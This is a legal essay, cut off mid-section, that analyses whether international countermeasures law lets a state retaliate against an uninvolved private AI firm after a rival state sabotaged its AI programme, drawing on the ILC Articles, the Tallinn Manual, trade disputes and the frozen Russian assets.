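# The international law of countermeasures and retaliatory sabotage of private AI firms

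## What countermeasures are, and a test case involving AI firms

In international law, a countermeasure is an act that would normally breach one state's obligation to another, but that the law excuses because it presses the other state to stop or repair an earlier breach. It must not involve force. A state might withhold payments it owes, suspend rights it has granted under a trade treaty, or freeze the other government's assets. These acts are lawful only temporarily, only in relation to the state that broke the law first, and only if the state taking them meets strict conditions.

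Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, traces countermeasures to the 1800s, although the word became common only in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The older word, "reprisal", also covered armed force. According to the International Law Commission (2007), a United Nations body of legal experts, lawyers now mostly use "reprisal" for acts in wartime and "countermeasure" for the rest. The classic disputes concerned treaties, air routes and a river, but governments and scholars now apply the same law to cyber operations. That law would also govern a state that answered an attack on its AI programme by sabotaging private AI companies in the attacker's territory.

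### Law without a police force

No police force enforces international law. The UN Security Council can order measures, including military ones, but only to maintain or restore international peace and security, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. International courts generally need the consent of both states before they can decide a case. For most breaches, enforcement therefore falls to the state that suffered them. The International Law Commission describes countermeasures as a feature of this decentralised system. It also warns that self-help is open to abuse, especially because states are so unequal in power. The conditions on countermeasures exist to limit that abuse.

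Dias uses Costa Rica to illustrate an injured state's position. From April to June 2022, ransomware (software that locks victims out of their data until they pay) paralysed the country's tax and customs systems, stopped teachers' pay and kept health workers from patients' records. The attackers, two criminal groups based in Russia, wanted $25 million. The government refused to pay, declared a national emergency and asked Microsoft, the United States, Israel and Spain for technical help. If a state was behind the attack, or unlawfully failed to stop it, Costa Rica could also have tried to disable the servers that launched the ransomware, frozen assets, or suspended payments to that state until it put things right. The response need not be of the same kind as the offence, so a state may answer a cyber operation with a financial measure, or a breach in the physical world with a cyber operation.

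Countermeasures depend on an internationally wrongful act, which is conduct that is attributable to a state and breaches one of that state's international obligations. Attribution is the set of legal rules that decide when conduct counts as the act of a state. An intelligence service's conduct in its official capacity counts, even if its officers exceed their orders. A private gang's conduct counts if the gang was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. The responsible state is the one that committed the breach, and the injured state is the one whose rights were breached.

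The responsible state then owes the injured state cessation and reparation. Cessation means stopping the breach if it is continuing, and offering assurances against repetition where the circumstances call for them. Reparation means making good the injury, which can involve restoring the earlier situation (restitution) or paying for damage, including proven loss of profits (compensation). For whatever neither of these repairs, the state can acknowledge the breach or formally apologize (satisfaction). An injured state can use countermeasures to press a reluctant state to perform these duties.

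### Retorsion, self-defence and necessity

States seldom announce that they are taking a countermeasure, so outsiders often struggle to distinguish countermeasures from other forms of self-help. A rare example of open reliance on the doctrine, according to Dias, is the European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that allows the EU to respond to unlawful economic pressure from other countries.

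Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaches no obligation, such as breaking off diplomatic relations or ending voluntary aid. It needs no legal excuse, so the conditions for countermeasures do not apply to it. For example, a state that stops selling computer chips to a rival engages in retorsion if it never agreed to sell them. If a treaty requires it to allow the sales, the same embargo is a breach, and the state has to justify it as a countermeasure or on some other ground.

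Self-defence permits military force, but only in response to an armed attack, meaning a grave use of force. The plea of necessity excuses a breach of international law if the breach is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. Unlike a countermeasure, it does not require the other state to have done anything wrong.

When one party materially breaches a treaty, the other may be entitled to suspend or end it, which changes the obligations themselves. A state taking a countermeasure temporarily does not perform an obligation that remains in force. "Sanction" has no settled legal meaning, and the International Law Commission calls the term imprecise. A sanction may be retorsion or a countermeasure, depending on whether it breaches an international obligation.

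### The ILC Articles

The usual reference for the rules is the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), or ILC Articles, a set of 59 articles that the International Law Commission adopted on 3 August 2001. Under Article 22, an act that breaches an obligation to another state is not wrongful if, and to the extent that, it is a valid countermeasure against that state. Article 22 does not excuse the act's breach of any obligation to a third state. Articles 49 to 54 set out the conditions for a valid countermeasure.

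| Condition | Article | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier breach | 49(1) | The other state has committed an internationally wrongful act. |
| Who may act | 49(1), 54 | The injured state may act. The text leaves the rights of other states open. |
| Target | 49(1), 49(2) | The injured state withholds performance only of obligations that it owes to the responsible state. |
| Purpose | 49(1) | The measure serves to induce cessation or reparation. |
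| Duration and reversibility | 49(2), 49(3), 53 | The measure ends once the responsible state complies, and as far as possible allows normal performance to resume. |
| Protected obligations | 50 | The injured state refrains from the threat or use of force. It continues to respect fundamental human rights, humanitarian bans on reprisals, other peremptory norms, applicable dispute-settlement procedures, and the inviolability of diplomats and consuls. |
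| Proportionality | 51 | The measure is commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights in question. |
| Demand and notice | 52(1), 52(2) | The injured state calls on the responsible state to comply, gives notice of its decision and offers to negotiate. Urgent measures to preserve its rights may come before the notice and the offer. |
| Pending case | 52(3), 52(4) | The injured state suspends its measures if the breach has ceased and a court with binding powers has the dispute before it, unless the responsible state obstructs the procedure in bad faith. |

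A peremptory norm, such as the prohibition of genocide, is a rule so basic that states cannot set it aside even by treaty. The prior demand is the call to comply under Article 52(1). It is separate from the notice that countermeasures are coming, although a state may deliver the two close together or at the same time.

The ILC Articles draw their force from customary international law, the unwritten rules that form when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. They are not a treaty. Dias finds little debate that custom entitles an injured state to take countermeasures and that the ILC Articles mostly reflect its conditions for doing so. Tribunals have also accepted the right. In 1978 arbitrators upheld American measures against French airlines in a dispute over air services. In 1997 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ruled that Czechoslovakia had acted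 unlawfully when it diverted the Danube in response to Hungary's abandonment of a joint dam project. The court found the diversion disproportionate but did not question that injured states may take countermeasures. The International Law Commission drew on both decisions in its commentary.

The right to take countermeasures is agreed, but not every condition on it is. The requirements to make a prior demand and give notice are contentious for cyber operations, because a warning may give the target time to prepare. *Tallinn Workshops on International Law and Cyber Operations* (Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) records a range of opinion at a meeting in February 2022. One participant thought a state need not give notice of a countermeasure as such, but generally must call on the offending state to stop.

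The law is even less settled on whether an injured state's allies may also take countermeasures. The International Law Commission called the practice "embryonic" in 2001 and left the question open. *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (Delerue, 2025) identified eleven states that had taken a position on the question for cyber operations, of which only six clearly supported some form of countermeasure by uninjured states.

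Special rules can also displace the general ones. For example, members of the World Trade Organization need its authorisation before they suspend trade concessions in response to another member not complying with a WTO ruling.

Much of the evidence about what governments accept comes from national positions, their published statements of how they think international law applies to cyber operations. According to Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, 37 states had such a position in October 2026. Roughly four in five of the UN's 193 members have not published one. Any claim that "states agree" on a condition for cyber countermeasures is therefore based on the positions of a minority, and the others' silence is hard to read as consent.

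### The Tallinn Manual

Lawyers who apply these conditions to cyber operations often start from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, published in 2017. Nineteen international lawyers wrote it under the direction of Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College and the University of Exeter. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn led the project. The first edition, published in 2013, concentrated on the most severe operations, those that amount to a use of force or take place during armed conflict. The second added the more common incidents below that level, for which countermeasures are one of the main legal responses. Schmitt said the second edition's 154 rules reflected the experts' consensus, according to Defense Daily.

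The Manual is not legally binding. According to the CCDCOE, it represents only its authors' views, not those of NATO or any state. *Lex lata comes with a date* quotes Schmitt describing it as "a restatement of the law" that "does not make law". Its rules are good evidence of what a group of specialists thought customary law required when they wrote, but weaker evidence of what governments accept. Where a government has published a different view, that view is better evidence of how the government understands the law.

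Rules 20 to 25 deal with countermeasures. Rule 20 states the general principle, and the others cover the purpose of countermeasures (Rule 21), limitations on them (Rule 22), proportionality (Rule 23), which states may take them (Rule 24), and their effect on third parties (Rule 25). Rule 26 covers necessity.

The 2017 text remains the current edition, but a third is in preparation, again under Schmitt, and the CCDCOE has invited experts from around the world to contribute. According to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the timetable presented at the February 2022 workshop was to consult states in 2024 and 2025, finish the manuscript in 2026 and publish in 2027. The result would again be "academic work, not law". The profile *Prof. Marko MILANOVIC* (2026), about one of the general editors, still described the project as ongoing in April 2026.

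### The test case

The following dispute is fictional, and so are its figures.

State A and State B are at peace, and their dispute is not before any court. State B's intelligence service corrupts a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) in State A's national AI programme and deletes saved models. The attack costs State A $400 million and delays the programme by three months.

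State A considers four operations in response, each against the same private AI firm in State B. The firm had no part in the attack.

- A 30-day outage: the firm cannot use its systems for that time. State A can lift the outage whenever it chooses, although the firm does not get the lost days back.
- Permanent deletion: the firm loses its models for good.
- Covert corruption: the firm's training produces faulty models, and at first neither the firm nor State B knows that State A is the cause.
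- Physical damage: the firm's data centre suffers material harm.

State B's original act also has three variants. In the first, State B steals copies of State A's models and damages nothing, so State A loses its secrets but not the $400 million or the three months. In the second, State B has done the damage described above and the attack is over. In the third, State B's service is still corrupting the programme's work.

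What State A can demand depends on whether the attack is over. Under Article 14 of the ILC Articles, a breach completed in a moment does not become a continuing one merely because its effects last. If State B deleted the models in March and then withdrew, the breach is over, even if State A is still rebuilding them in June. State B owes reparation, and perhaps assurances that it will not do the same again. If the attack continues, State A can also demand that it stop.

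State A must also identify the obligation that State B breached. One possibility is the obligation to respect another state's sovereignty, meaning its rights over its territory. Most states that have spoken on the subject treat a violation of sovereignty as a wrongful act in itself, but the United Kingdom does not. A second possibility is prohibited intervention, which means coercing a state in matters that international law leaves it to decide. The gravest is a use of force, which Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans. Lawyers usually judge whether a cyber operation is a use of force by comparing its scale and effects with those of physical force. Theft alone is the hardest variant to fit into any of these categories, and if State B breached no obligation, State A has no right to take countermeasures.

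The same obligations apply to State A's response. An operation against the firm needs an excuse only if it would breach an obligation State A owes to State B. The firm is private, but it operates on State B's territory, so harming it may also infringe State B's rights.

### Four answers

There are four main views on whether State A may act against the firm. The restrictive view is that retaliation and lasting sabotage are not countermeasures, because the law allows pressure towards compliance but not punishment. The permissive view is that State A may target a private firm to put pressure on the state where the firm operates, provided State A meets the other conditions. A third view is that sabotage below the level of force breaks no rule, so State A needs no excuse. The fourth is that permission can come from outside the law of countermeasures, through self-defence, limited force or necessity.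 Someone could accept different views for different operations, for example by treating the outage as a lawful countermeasure but ruling out deletion altogether.

Many writers are strict on one condition and flexible on another, so few fit one of these positions on every point. A writer's view on warning, for instance, is a poor guide to their view on who may act. Dias, for example, considers the existing rules flexible enough to allow covert and rapid responses to unlawful cyber operations, but finds that a state not injured by the breach, directly or indirectly, has no right to take countermeasures on the victim's behalf.

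## The restrictive view: retaliation and lasting sabotage are not countermeasures

The first objection to State A's plans is their purpose. Under Article 49(1) of the ILC Articles, an injured state may take countermeasures "only" to induce the responsible state to stop its breach and repair the injury. An operation meant to punish State B, frighten it or hold back its AI industry has another purpose, so State B's earlier attack does not excuse it. Permanent sabotage is also objectionable because State A cannot undo it when State B complies, which leaves State B with little to gain by complying.

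### From reprisals to countermeasures

International law once allowed more retaliation. Schmitt (2014), in *"Below the Threshold" Cyber Operations*, traces countermeasures to the peacetime reprisals of the early twentieth century, which could include armed force. Even then, the tribunal in the 1928 Naulilaa arbitration between Portugal and Germany required reprisals to respect humanity and good faith, as the International Law Commission notes in the *Countermeasures* chapter of its commentary on the ILC Articles. The UN Charter of 1945 banned force except in narrow circumstances, and in 1970 the General Assembly declared that states have a duty to refrain from forcible reprisals.

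The ban on force left open whether a state could punish another by peaceful means. Dias notes suggestions, including one from France in 1998, that countermeasures share the punitive purpose of reprisals. The Commission took the opposite view. According to the United Nations report on its 2000 session, members insisted that countermeasures could "in no case" be punitive. At the same session, James Crawford, the lawyer in charge of the draft, argued against a rule that would have tied the response to the kind of obligation breached. He said that "a tooth for a tooth" was no basis for countermeasures in the modern world. On his reasoning, State A cannot justify corrupting a firm's training simply by pointing out that State B corrupted a training run first.

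The wording of Article 49(1) also became stricter. Crawford's draft provided that an injured state "may take countermeasures" to induce compliance. Some members thought this sounded too much like a right, and one suggestion was that a state "may not take countermeasures unless" it met the conditions. The final text reads "may only take". The Commission explains in its commentary that "only" reflects the limited object of countermeasures and their exceptional nature.

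The rule limiting the purpose of countermeasures is one of the Commission's safeguards against abuse. No court has to approve a countermeasure in advance, so a state with a right to punish would decide for itself whether another state was guilty and how much that state should suffer. If the injured state may only press for compliance, the other state can end the pressure by complying.

Later decisions take the same view. In 2009 a World Trade Organization arbitrator, in a dispute over American cotton subsidies, described inducing compliance as "the only legitimate object" of countermeasures under Article 49. Dias finds general agreement today that countermeasures are not for punishing the wrongdoer. Few dispute this part of the restrictive view, but there is disagreement over which operations count as punishment.

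### What State A may demand

State A may press for cessation while State B's attack continues, and for reparation even after it has ended. The Commission explains in the commentary that reparation is a sufficient aim on its own because otherwise a state could do serious damage, stop, refuse to pay for any of it, and be immune from countermeasures. State A could seek the $400 million, any further loss it can prove from the three months' delay, and the return of the deleted models if State B kept copies.

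A missing apology is a weaker justification for countermeasures. Satisfaction, which includes apologies, is usually symbolic or supplementary, and the Commission considers it highly unlikely that a state could properly take countermeasures over a missing apology once the other state had stopped and paid compensation. It says that similar considerations apply to assurances and guarantees of non-repetition. The Commission treats both as questions of proportionality, so it doesn't rule out countermeasures in either case. If State B has attacked once, stopped and paid the $400 million, it would be hard for State A to justify continuing an outage to extract a promise not to attack again. State A would have a better argument that it needs the promise if State B had attacked repeatedly.

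### Punishment, deterrence and slowing a rival

According to Schmitt, retaliation, punishment and deterrence are not permissible purposes for countermeasures. Deterrence differs from a demand for guarantees, although both concern future attacks. State B can give a guarantee, and State A must then stop its countermeasures. Deterrence depends on State B remembering the harm and fearing more of it, and State B can do nothing now to complete it.

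Slowing State B's AI work fails for a similar reason. Reparation has to make good State A's own injury, and delaying a leading firm in State B returns none of State A's models or money. State A might argue that it lost three months and that delaying the firm by three months would restore the balance between the two states, but that is at most a coherent strategic aim, not reparation.

State A may have mixed motives, wanting compensation while also welcoming the delay to a competitor. Dias accepts that retaliatory and restorative measures can be hard to tell apart in practice. Tribunals can still examine the facts, as one did when it rejected Mexico's claim that a tax was a countermeasure against the United States. In the test case, the useful evidence would be whether State A asked for anything, offered to lift the measure in return, and did so once it got what it asked for.

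If State A shuts the firm down for exactly 30 days regardless of what State B does, the outage resembles punishment. State A can plausibly claim to be inducing compliance if it ties the outage to payment and treats 30 days as the maximum. If State B then pays on day 12, State A has no ground to continue the outage for the remaining 18 days.

Schmitt also argues that lawyers regard a measure as mere retaliation if it will only make the dispute worse, although he adds that states sometimes seem to retaliate anyway. He cites the arbitrators in the 1978 air services dispute, who said that a state taking countermeasures should bet on the other side's good sense rather than its weakness. He thinks this warning is especially relevant to cyber operations, because a fast exchange leaves governments little time to consider the consequences.

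### When the right begins and ends

A countermeasure responds to a breach that has already happened. Schmitt writes that the doctrine has no equivalent of anticipatory self-defence. If State A learns that State B plans to corrupt a training run next month, State A cannot sabotage anything in State B as a countermeasure, though it may have other legal grounds for doing so.

The rule is less rigid when attacks come in a series. Schmitt gives the example of repeated denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until its users cannot reach it. If the pattern makes it reasonable to expect more attacks, the injured state may act between them to make the other state stop the whole course of conduct. Dias reaches a similar result by treating closely connected operations as a single continuing breach. She would look at whether the same state carried them out, how close together they came, and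 whether one led to another.

Suppose State B's service corrupts one training run in January and another in February, and still has access to the programme's systems in March. State A can then argue that it need not wait for a third corrupted run before responding. It could not argue this if there had been only one attack, in January, and no sign of another.

The right to take countermeasures is also limited in time. Schmitt says that countermeasures are unavailable against a breach that is complete and unlikely to recur, but that they may continue after the breach has ended if the responsible state still owes reparation. State B would therefore not be fully protected when its service withdrew unless it had also repaired the injury.

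At that point Article 53 requires State A to end its measures, and the Commission says in the commentary that it must do so "forthwith". The WTO's Appellate Body, in a 2008 dispute over hormone-treated beef, read the article as allowing countermeasures to continue until the responsible state had fully complied. On that reading, a partial payment of $250 million would not oblige State A to end the outage altogether, though the smaller debt would affect how severe the outage could remain.

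Article 52(3) also requires State A to suspend its measures, even if State B has not yet paid, once the attack has stopped and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both states. The Commission reasoned that such a court can usually order interim protection, which serves much the same purpose as a countermeasure. Schmitt suggests that an injured state may keep its countermeasures in place if the court lacks that power.

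An agreement to arbitrate does not oblige a state to suspend its countermeasures until the tribunal exists and can deal with the case, and proceedings in the Security Council do not trigger this duty. If the attack was over and a tribunal took up the dispute on day 20 of the outage, State A would have to restore the firm's service "without undue delay". State A could shut the service down again if State B refused to appear, ignored an interim order or rejected the final decision.

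State A can meet these duties if it causes an outage, because it can end the outage. Deletion is hard to reconcile with them. Once the firm's models are gone, State A cannot suspend the measure when a tribunal takes the case or end it when State B pays.

### Reversible "as far as possible"

Article 49(2) limits countermeasures to non-performance "for the time being". An earlier draft referred simply to a state not complying with its obligations. According to the United Nations report, Crawford objected that this wording also covered permanent and irreparable breaches, and proposed referring to suspending performance instead. In the commentary, the Commission describes the aim as restoring lawful relations, and rules out "the creation of new situations which cannot be rectified" however the other state responds.

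Under Article 49(3), a state must also act, "as far as possible", in a way that lets it resume performance later. The Commission borrowed the idea from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a state that suspends a treaty must not do anything to prevent its revival. In its 1997 judgment on the Danube dams, the International Court of Justice said that a countermeasure must aim to induce compliance and "must therefore be reversible", but it decided the case on proportionality and did not apply the condition.

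The qualification "as far as possible" is important because almost every effective countermeasure does some irreversible harm. Some members of the Commission raised this in 2000 as an objection to the whole doctrine. Crawford answered that a measure would hurt the responsible state while it was in force, and that no one proposed to reverse those effects retrospectively. Dias gives the example of suspended aviation rights, which may cost airlines revenue they never recover.

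Schmitt applies the same reasoning to an outage. A state can end a denial-of-service operation and restore the service, so in his view the operation is not barred as a countermeasure even if users can't later do what it prevented them from doing. The 30-day outage in the test case therefore meets the reversibility requirement, even though the firm loses a month of revenue and training time. A strict version of the restrictive view that rejected the outage because of those losses would go beyond the ILC Articles.

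State A also has some freedom to choose between measures. If several would be lawful and effective, the Commission expects it to take one that allows it to resume performing its obligations. Dias reads this as a duty to prefer a reversible measure over an irreversible one, but not to find the most reversible measure.

### Deleted models and corrupted training

A defender of deletion could argue that Article 49(3) refers only to resuming performance of an obligation, not to undoing damage. State A's obligation is to respect State B's sovereignty. On this reading, State A can resume performance by staying out of State B's networks from the day after it deletes the models, so the breach is short even though its effects last.

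The argument has some force, because the Commission writes of reversibility "in terms of future legal relations between the two States". But accepting it would let a state destroy almost anything in a minute and then claim to have resumed performance. The Commission also says in the commentary that irreparable damage to the responsible state "could amount to punishment". The word "could" leaves room for exceptions, but State A would struggle to qualify for one. It could instead cause an outage that it can later lift, and under Article 49(3) it should prefer that kind of measure.

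Deletion is also a poor way to induce compliance. State A can offer to restore a suspended service in return for payment, but it cannot offer to restore models that no longer exist. It could threaten to delete more, but then the pressure would come from the threat, and the first deletion would mainly show that State A was serious, which is close to deterrence.

Backups do not necessarily make deletion lawful. Trained models are files, so a firm with intact copies elsewhere could reload them and resume work. Deletion would then cause a temporary outage rather than irreparable harm. But State A often will not know whether copies exist, are complete or have survived its operation. If it intends permanent loss, its purpose is unlawful even if the firm's precautions prevent that loss.

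State A could keep copies itself and promise to return them, which is closer to freezing property than to destroying it. However, the firm's models may be valuable partly because competitors do not have them, and returning the files would not restore that secrecy. State A could avoid this problem by locking the firm out of its own systems and restoring access on compliance, but this is in substance the same as the outage discussed above.

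Corrupted training is harder to classify. If the firm keeps checkpoints (saved versions of a model from earlier in its training) and State A later discloses exactly what it altered, the firm can return to a clean one and retrain from there. It loses computing time and some months of work, much as it would in a long outage. Without clean checkpoints or an honest disclosure, the firm may never be sure which of its models it can trust.

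The plan fails before it reaches that point because State A deliberately hides its responsibility from both the firm and State B at first. State B cannot yield to pressure if it does not know that the pressure exists or what would end it. State A could tell State B that relief depends on payment without revealing its technical methods, but until it does, the corruption only weakens the firm.

Physical damage to the data centre raises the same concern about lasting harm, but the first problem is that countermeasures may not involve force, even if the owner can repair everything. Schmitt considers a cyber operation clearly a use of force if it causes more than trivial damage to tangible objects.

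### Frozen and confiscated Russian assets

No tribunal has decided whether a state may delete a company's AI models as a countermeasure. The closest comparison is the debate over whether European and other governments may confiscate the Russian central bank assets they froze after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A freeze keeps Russia from using the money until governments lift it, while confiscation would take the money away, perhaps to pay for the damage.

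Dias describes the objection that confiscating Russian assets is irreversible and so cannot be a countermeasure, and notes that a similar objection could apply to cyber operations that permanently destroy property. She does not accept that the objection rules out every confiscation. A government could revoke the seizure and repay the money once Russia complied, and taking the money may put more pressure on Russia than freezing it. But she warns that irreversible measures "could easily amount to punishment" and are less likely to restore the earlier relationship. Writers in Just Security go further and defend transferring the assets to Ukraine as a lawful way to induce Russia to end its aggression.

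The European Commission's 2025 proposal was more cautious. As Buatte (2025) describes it in *Russian Assets Redux*, the plan was to lend Ukraine €140 billion. Bonds would have replaced the cash that Russia held in Europe, and Russia would have kept its legal claim to the money it was ultimately owed. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that outright confiscation would be problematic, but that a loan could count as temporary and reversible if Euroclear, the Brussels institution that holds most of the assets, could repay Russia on demand once sanctions ended. Repayment would probably not be that simple, according to the post, because Russia might be entitled to its money before Ukraine had repaid the loan.

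The scheme's legal design did not persuade everyone. Verfassungsblog (2025) quotes the Belgian prime minister's reply that Europeans might believe the scheme was not confiscation, but "others will see things differently, and act accordingly". According to the Italian institute IAI, EU leaders failed to agree on the scheme in December 2025 and instead approved €90 billion of joint borrowing for Ukraine.

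The EU has neither adopted the idea nor abandoned it. In August 2026, the European Commission said that using the assets was still under consideration, and four member states wanted to reopen the debate (The Brussels Times, *European Commission confirms frozen Russian assets still on the agenda*, 2026). By November, the EU's ambassador to Ukraine was keeping the assets out of talks on the bloc's next long-term budget (Shandra, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*, 2026).

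This history only partly supports the restrictive view. Supporters of the loan were careful to present it as reversible, which suggests that they thought reversibility mattered. But Belgium also feared the financial consequences of using the money, so the decision to borrow is not clear evidence that governments think confiscation is unlawful. The assets also belong to the Russian state. Most of the governments holding them are not direct victims of the invasion, which raises a separate dispute about who may take countermeasures.

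The comparison with Russian money is weakest as a justification for deleting models. Some defend confiscation because a government can repay Russia the same sum from another account. That defence does not extend to deleting a model with no surviving copy, because the firm would have to train another, which might not behave in the same way.

### Disabling the means of attack

The best reply to the restrictive view is Dias's argument that State A's countermeasure can stop the attack directly, even though the word "induce" suggests pressure on State B to change its own conduct. A "hack back" that disables the servers behind an attack brings about cessation directly, and a state that withholds money it owes to the wrongdoer may directly obtain part of its reparation.

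Her argument rests partly on the word "induce", which can reasonably include obtaining or securing compliance. Several governments used such terms when they commented on the ILC Articles. She also doubts that direct and indirect action can be firmly distinguished, since countermeasures are coercive in either case. For example, a state may freeze assets both to put pressure on their owner and to keep the owner from using them in the breach.

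In 2005, a WTO panel gave some support to a narrower reading in a dispute over Mexican taxes on soft drinks. It observed that the Commission spoke of inducing compliance and, except in a reference to the European Union's procedures, not of enforcing it. However, the panel was interpreting an exception in a trade agreement and did not have to decide whether a state may disable an attacker's servers. Dias has the better argument on that question, because it would be odd if State A could cut off State B's trade to make the attack stop but could not switch off the machine carrying it out.

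Her argument applies even to private property if State B is using it for the attack. If State B's service ran its operation through a company's rented servers, State A could disable those servers to stop the breach. But her argument would not justify erasing the company's unrelated models, because that would do nothing to stop the operation.

The AI firm in the test case is even further removed. It had no part in the attack, and State B's service does not depend on its systems, so shutting the firm down would not end the service's access to State A's programme. The shutdown would not repair the injury either, because the firm's lost revenue does not go to State A. It could affect State B's conduct only indirectly, if the government cares enough about the firm to stop the attack or pay. State A therefore has to rely on ordinary inducement, which requires a demand that State B can meet and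 a measure that State A can lift.

### The three variants of State B's act

If State B only copied State A's models, and if the theft breached an obligation, State A could seek compensation for proven loss and the return or destruction of the copies. On Dias's reading of "induce", State A might also delete the stolen copies from the service's own machines, directly obtaining part of its reparation. This is the strongest case for any deletion in the dispute, but it does not extend to the firm's models, because State B did not steal them and deleting them would repair nothing. An outage at the firm remains arguable as pressure for reparation, although State A's claim is harder to measure because it has not lost the $400 million or the three months.

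If the destructive attack is over, reparation is the main lawful aim. State A may not shut the firm down out of anger or to help its own programme catch up. It may be able to justify an outage that ends when State B pays for the damage, if the outage meets the other conditions for countermeasures. Deletion does not qualify because it is lasting and leaves State B nothing to recover by paying. Covert corruption does not qualify while State B is unaware of it, and revealing it later would help only if State A could still reverse most of the harm.

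If State B's service is still corrupting the programme's work, State A can also demand cessation. Disabling the service's servers would aim to stop the attack directly, while an outage at the firm would put pressure on State B to stop it. The continuing attack makes either measure more urgent, but it does not make deleting the firm's models any more reversible or any better at stopping the service. Once the attack ends, State A can no longer justify the outage as a way to stop it, and can keep the firm offline only while State B still owes reparation.

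## The permissive view: a private firm may be hit to press its state

The objections of the restrictive view do not rule out a reversible outage tied to a demand that State B can meet. But the outage harms a company that has done State A no wrong. Supporters of the permissive view answer that State A's duty not to interfere with computer systems in State B is owed to State B, whoever owns the systems. State B's own breach can therefore temporarily excuse State A from that duty. The view is harder to defend where State A also has a duty to the company itself, to the people who depend on it, or to a third country.

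### Object and target

Schmitt separates the object of a countermeasure from its target. The object is the state whose conduct the measure is supposed to change, and it has to be the responsible state. The target is whatever the measure disrupts, and it may be private. In his example, one state's government agencies break into another state's private banks and alter their data to destroy confidence in the banking system. The injured state does the same to private banks in the first state. Schmitt considers this response appropriate because the first state committed a wrongful act and the response is designed to end it. He does not require the banks to have had any part in the intrusion.

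He reaches the opposite result when a private firm attacks a foreign competitor on its own initiative. The competitor's state may not take countermeasures against that firm unless the firm's state is responsible for the attack or has wrongfully failed to control it. Countermeasures respond to a state's breach, so a firm's own guilt or innocence does not decide whether it may be targeted. A blameless bank can therefore be a lawful target when an aggressive company is not, even though the company may deserve it more.

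*Beyond State-Centrism* (Schmitt and Watts, 2016) accepts a "hack back" against a private group if its host state failed in a duty to stop it. The group's computers are then the target, and the host state, which committed the breach, is the object of the countermeasure. Another passage says that a state may not take countermeasures against a non-state actor unless that actor's operations are attributable to a state. Read alone, that passage would protect the AI firm and so seems to contradict the permissive view, but the reason Schmitt and Watts give is that only states can commit internationally wrongful acts.

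That example gives State A limited support, because the private group is the source of the harm, and Schmitt and Watts do not discuss a company that had nothing to do with it. The bank example is closer to the test case, but it is one scholar's illustration, and it involves banks hit in response to an attack on banks. In the test case, State A's programme is public and the firm is private. The law does not require the targets to match, though a tribunal might find a matching target easier to accept.

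### Whose right the sabotage infringes

The legal argument depends on who holds the right that State A would infringe. According to Schmitt and Watts, a state has sovereign authority over all property, persons and activities on its territory, whether public or private. They add that the threshold for violating sovereignty, wherever it lies, is the same for private systems as for government ones. If State A breaks into the firm's network and shuts it down, the right at stake under the law of sovereignty is State B's. The firm may have remedies under national law, but it cannot insist that State A respect State B's sovereignty.

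State A owes State B a duty to respect State B's territory, so Article 49(2) of the ILC Articles allows State A to suspend that duty. The Article contains no exception for obligations whose breach would hurt a private person.

State A's outage might also breach the rule against intervention. Schmitt and Watts think that operations against companies do not generally amount to prohibited intervention, because they do not coerce the state. They make an exception if the aim is to force the host state to take a particular decision on a matter that it is free to decide. The outage is meant to force State B to pay reparation, but State B already owes the reparation and so is not free to decide whether to pay it. Even if the outage did count as intervention, State A also owes the duty not to intervene to State B, so the countermeasures defence could excuse both breaches. State A would lose this defence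 if it demanded more than it was owed, for example that State B give up AI research.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* follows the same structure. Rule 20 does not confine countermeasures to government systems. Rule 25 prohibits a countermeasure that violates a legal obligation owed to "a third State or other party". Harm to a person or state therefore falls under Rule 25 only if State A breaches an obligation it owes them.

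### Companies in trade and aviation disputes

Governments have long put pressure on each other through companies. Dias lists the suspension of trade and investment rights among the traditional examples of countermeasures. Trade, investment and aviation treaties bind governments, but businesses bear most of the cost when a government suspends one.

The International Law Commission accepts in its commentary on the ILC Articles that countermeasures can harm private companies. If an injured state suspends a trade agreement, for example, companies may lose business or even go bankrupt. The Commission says such effects cannot be entirely avoided, and that those affected cannot complain "if they have no individual rights in the matter".

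The 1978 air services arbitration is the best-known case. France had refused to let Pan Am, a private American airline, switch to a smaller aircraft in London on flights from the American west coast. The United States responded with an order against Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal compared the companies' losses on each side and weighed the principles at stake between the governments. It did not suggest that the airlines' losses made the measure unlawful. But Air France was state-owned, so the case is weaker authority for hitting a private firm.

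A dispute over bananas is a clearer example of private companies bearing the cost. In 1999, with the authorisation of the World Trade Organization, the United States imposed duties of 100 per cent on selected European goods because Europe had kept unlawful rules on banana imports. The duties affected two Italian companies that had no connection with bananas, a battery maker and a maker of spectacle cases. They sought compensation from the European Union, not from the United States, and the EU's highest court rejected their claims in 2008. The WTO's special procedure governed the American duties, so the case does not prove a general rule, but the United States was similarly putting pressure on Europe through uninvolved firms.

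A state's intent to harm a company does not by itself give the company a right under international law. This weakens the objection that the Commission was describing "indirect or collateral" effects, whereas State A would choose the firm and attack it deliberately. Governments that retaliate in trade disputes also choose which industries to hurt.

A more serious difference is where the injured state acts. In the trade and aviation cases, it withdrew a treaty benefit by closing its own market or airspace, whereas State A would disable a working business in State B's territory. This difference does not exclude the operation, because Article 49(2) covers duties to refrain as well as duties to provide benefits. But the older practice establishes only that private losses are no automatic bar, not that governments accept sabotage as a way of causing them.

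### Mexico's tax on drinks made with corn syrup

In three arbitrations over a Mexican tax, companies claimed to have rights of their own. All three arose under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which then bound Canada, Mexico and the United States. Several American producers had invested in Mexico to sell high-fructose corn syrup there, a sweetener that competes with sugar in soft drinks.

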